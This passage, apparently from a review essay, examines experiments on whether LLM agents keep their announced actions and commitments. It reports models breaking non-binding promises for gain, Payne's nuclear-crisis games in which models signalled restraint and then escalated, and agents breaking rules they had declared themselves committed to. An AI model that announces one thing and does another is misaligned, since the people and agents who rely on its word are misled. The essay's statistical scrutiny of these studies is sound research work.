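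Much of the 56.6% could come from agents that simply ignore the announcement. Suppose an agent always takes the action it considers best. In a game with two actions, an assigned announcement will differ from that action half the time. In a game with six actions, it will differ five times out of six, or 83%. With three games of each kind, the average is

(3 × 50% + 3 × 83.3%) / 6 = 66.7%

GPT-5-mini departed from its announced action 66.7% of the time. In groups of three, it did so 50% of the time in each two-action game and 83% of the time in each six-action game. An agent choosing at random would have the same rates, but GPT-5-mini's departures in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods were always in the profitable direction. It seems to have followed a policy that didn't depend on what it had announced.

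The researchers ran each scenario five times at a temperature of 1, which gives another way to look for slips. If a model broke its promise with a 56.6% probability in every run of a two-action game, all five runs would agree in only 7% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs all agreed in 92.7%, so its choices depended mostly on the scenario. GPT-5's runs all agreed in 61.4% and Qwen3-30B's in 22.2%, so chance played a much larger part in Qwen's choices.

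The published rates don't show this variation because the researchers counted only the most common of the five choices in each scenario. So a scenario where an agent breaks its promise three times out of five counts the same as one where it breaks it every time.

Most of the models showed little or no awareness in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Another language model scored 20,428 cases from 1 (the reasoning never mentions the announcement) to 5 (the reasoning discusses strategy or the fact that the action is private), and most scored low. The low scores are consistent with the agents ignoring the announcements, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so an agent might have noticed the conflict and left it out of a two-sentence explanation.

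### Signals in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crisis games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides declared an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and Payne scored the aggressiveness of each on a scale that went up to 1,000.

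Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled on 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini on 50%. When Claude's actions scored below 200 for seriousness, 84% matched its signals. Between 200 and 500, only 27% matched and 70% were more aggressive than announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

Part of that pattern could come from sorting the turns by action. If an agent usually signals and acts with restraint but occasionally acts more aggressively at random, most of its aggressive actions will exceed their signals. An opponent needs to know how often Claude goes further than a particular signal, which sorting the turns by signal would measure more directly.

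GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline, where its median highest escalation was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended games. It won six of its eight games with deadlines and lost all four open-ended games. In the open-ended games, opponents had learned that it reliably showed restraint, and they took advantage of this.

One of the simulation's most dramatic reversals was partly an accident. Near the end of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a large nuclear campaign, scored at 725, and then chose it. The simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one at random, and here it turned the campaign into full nuclear war. Anyone who compared only the signal with the outcome would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 had chosen something other than what it announced.

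Twenty-one games can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but they are too few to measure reliably how often it occurs. If deadlines made no difference, randomly dividing GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses between its four open-ended and eight deadline games would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the gap. The rates of matching signals are based on more data, 329 turns in total, but turns within a game aren't separate runs. A better estimate would require many new games with the same scenario and the same pair of models.

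### Promises outside games

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports much lower rates of rule-breaking in an experiment that put agents under pressure. Agents from three model families stated how committed they were to complying with their rules. A judge rated the commitment as strong or absolute in every run, but the agents then broke it in 2.9% of runs with Gemma, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 6.2% with GLM.

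These rates could come from random slips or from a few scenarios where the agent nearly always gives in. Either way, asking the agent about its commitment doesn't help an operator predict which runs will go wrong, because the agent gave the same answer every time.

Some promises fail simply because the agent's deployment makes them impossible to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines these promises. For example, an agent with no memory between conversations might promise to remember a customer's preference. Repeating the run would give a failure rate of 100%, but that rate would not measure the agent's willingness to keep its word. A tester should therefore check that the agent is able to keep a promise before treating a failure as a choice.

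### Does talking make play steadier?

Non-binding messages can affect how agents play. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both do better if they cooperate but each gains by defecting. They used four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six descriptions of the situation. In half the conditions, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

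The researchers calculated the share of agents that cooperated in each of the ten rounds and measured how far these shares deviated from a smooth curve. Messages significantly reduced the deviation in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and description, and significantly increased it in none. For Qwen 2.5 7B with a neutral description, the typical deviation fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

The researchers didn't compare messages with actions, so a smooth curve doesn't show that the agents kept their promises. The curve could be smooth even if individual agents were inconsistent. If each agent tossed a fair coin in every round, the average over 200 agents would stay close to 50%. An agent that alternated between cooperating and defecting would look unstable, although its next move would be predictable.

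This happened to some extent when the researchers set the temperature to 0. Without messages, Qwen's games went the same way in every repetition, but its deviation was 0.52 for five of the six descriptions. Messages removed most or all of that deviation. Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B were perfectly steady without messages, but messages made their play less steady when the prompt described a social situation.

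In networks of 50 agents, limiting each message to one word made some models play less steadily than they did with no messages at all. The researchers suggest that one word gives too little context for agents to agree on what it means. The experiment included only small models, so it is unclear whether any of this applies to larger ones.

### When breaking a promise costs something

In most of these games, announcements were free and non-binding, and agents were prompted to maximise their own outcome. An agent that broke its announcement under these conditions might still keep a commitment if breaking it carried a penalty. Experiments with contracts test this more directly.

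In *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 agents could propose contracts before they acted. Agents could still defect after agreeing to a contract, but they would then owe the other players a penalty it specified, which the software collected automatically. In one example, an agent earned $20 by keeping the agreement and $30 by breaking it. A $15 penalty reduced the earnings from breaking it to $15, so the agent did better by cooperating.

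With contracts, total earnings tripled in the Prisoner's Dilemma, rose by 40% in a public goods game, and rose by 33% in a more complicated game where agents harvest apples that grow back more slowly if they pick too many. The experiment used only 5 to 10 runs per condition with a model that is now old. Giving the agents more freedom to design the contracts made their results worse, so the model may have struggled to work out good terms.

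Tests on newer models support the same conclusion. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four ways to support cooperation: repeated play, showing agents each other's past behaviour, contracts, and mediators that can act for the agents. Each agent proposes a contract or mediator, and the group votes on which to use. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), all the tested models defected without such support, and contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation through repeated play declined when agents kept meeting different partners.

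Agents can also benefit from contracts that they negotiate themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this in a game where agents bargain while trying to reach a goal. Some contracts were written in code, while others were in ordinary language and needed interpretation when applied. The researchers found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

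These results show that penalties can change what agents do, as one would expect if agents follow incentives. They don't show how often an agent breaks a contract when the penalty clearly outweighs the gain. An experimenter could measure this by raising the penalty in small steps and running the agent many times at each one. In the $20 and $30 example, an agent that cares only about money should stop breaking the contract once the penalty passes $10. If the agent kept breaking it at a similar rate for every penalty well above $10, those breaks would look much more like random slips than the broken announcements in the free-talk games do.
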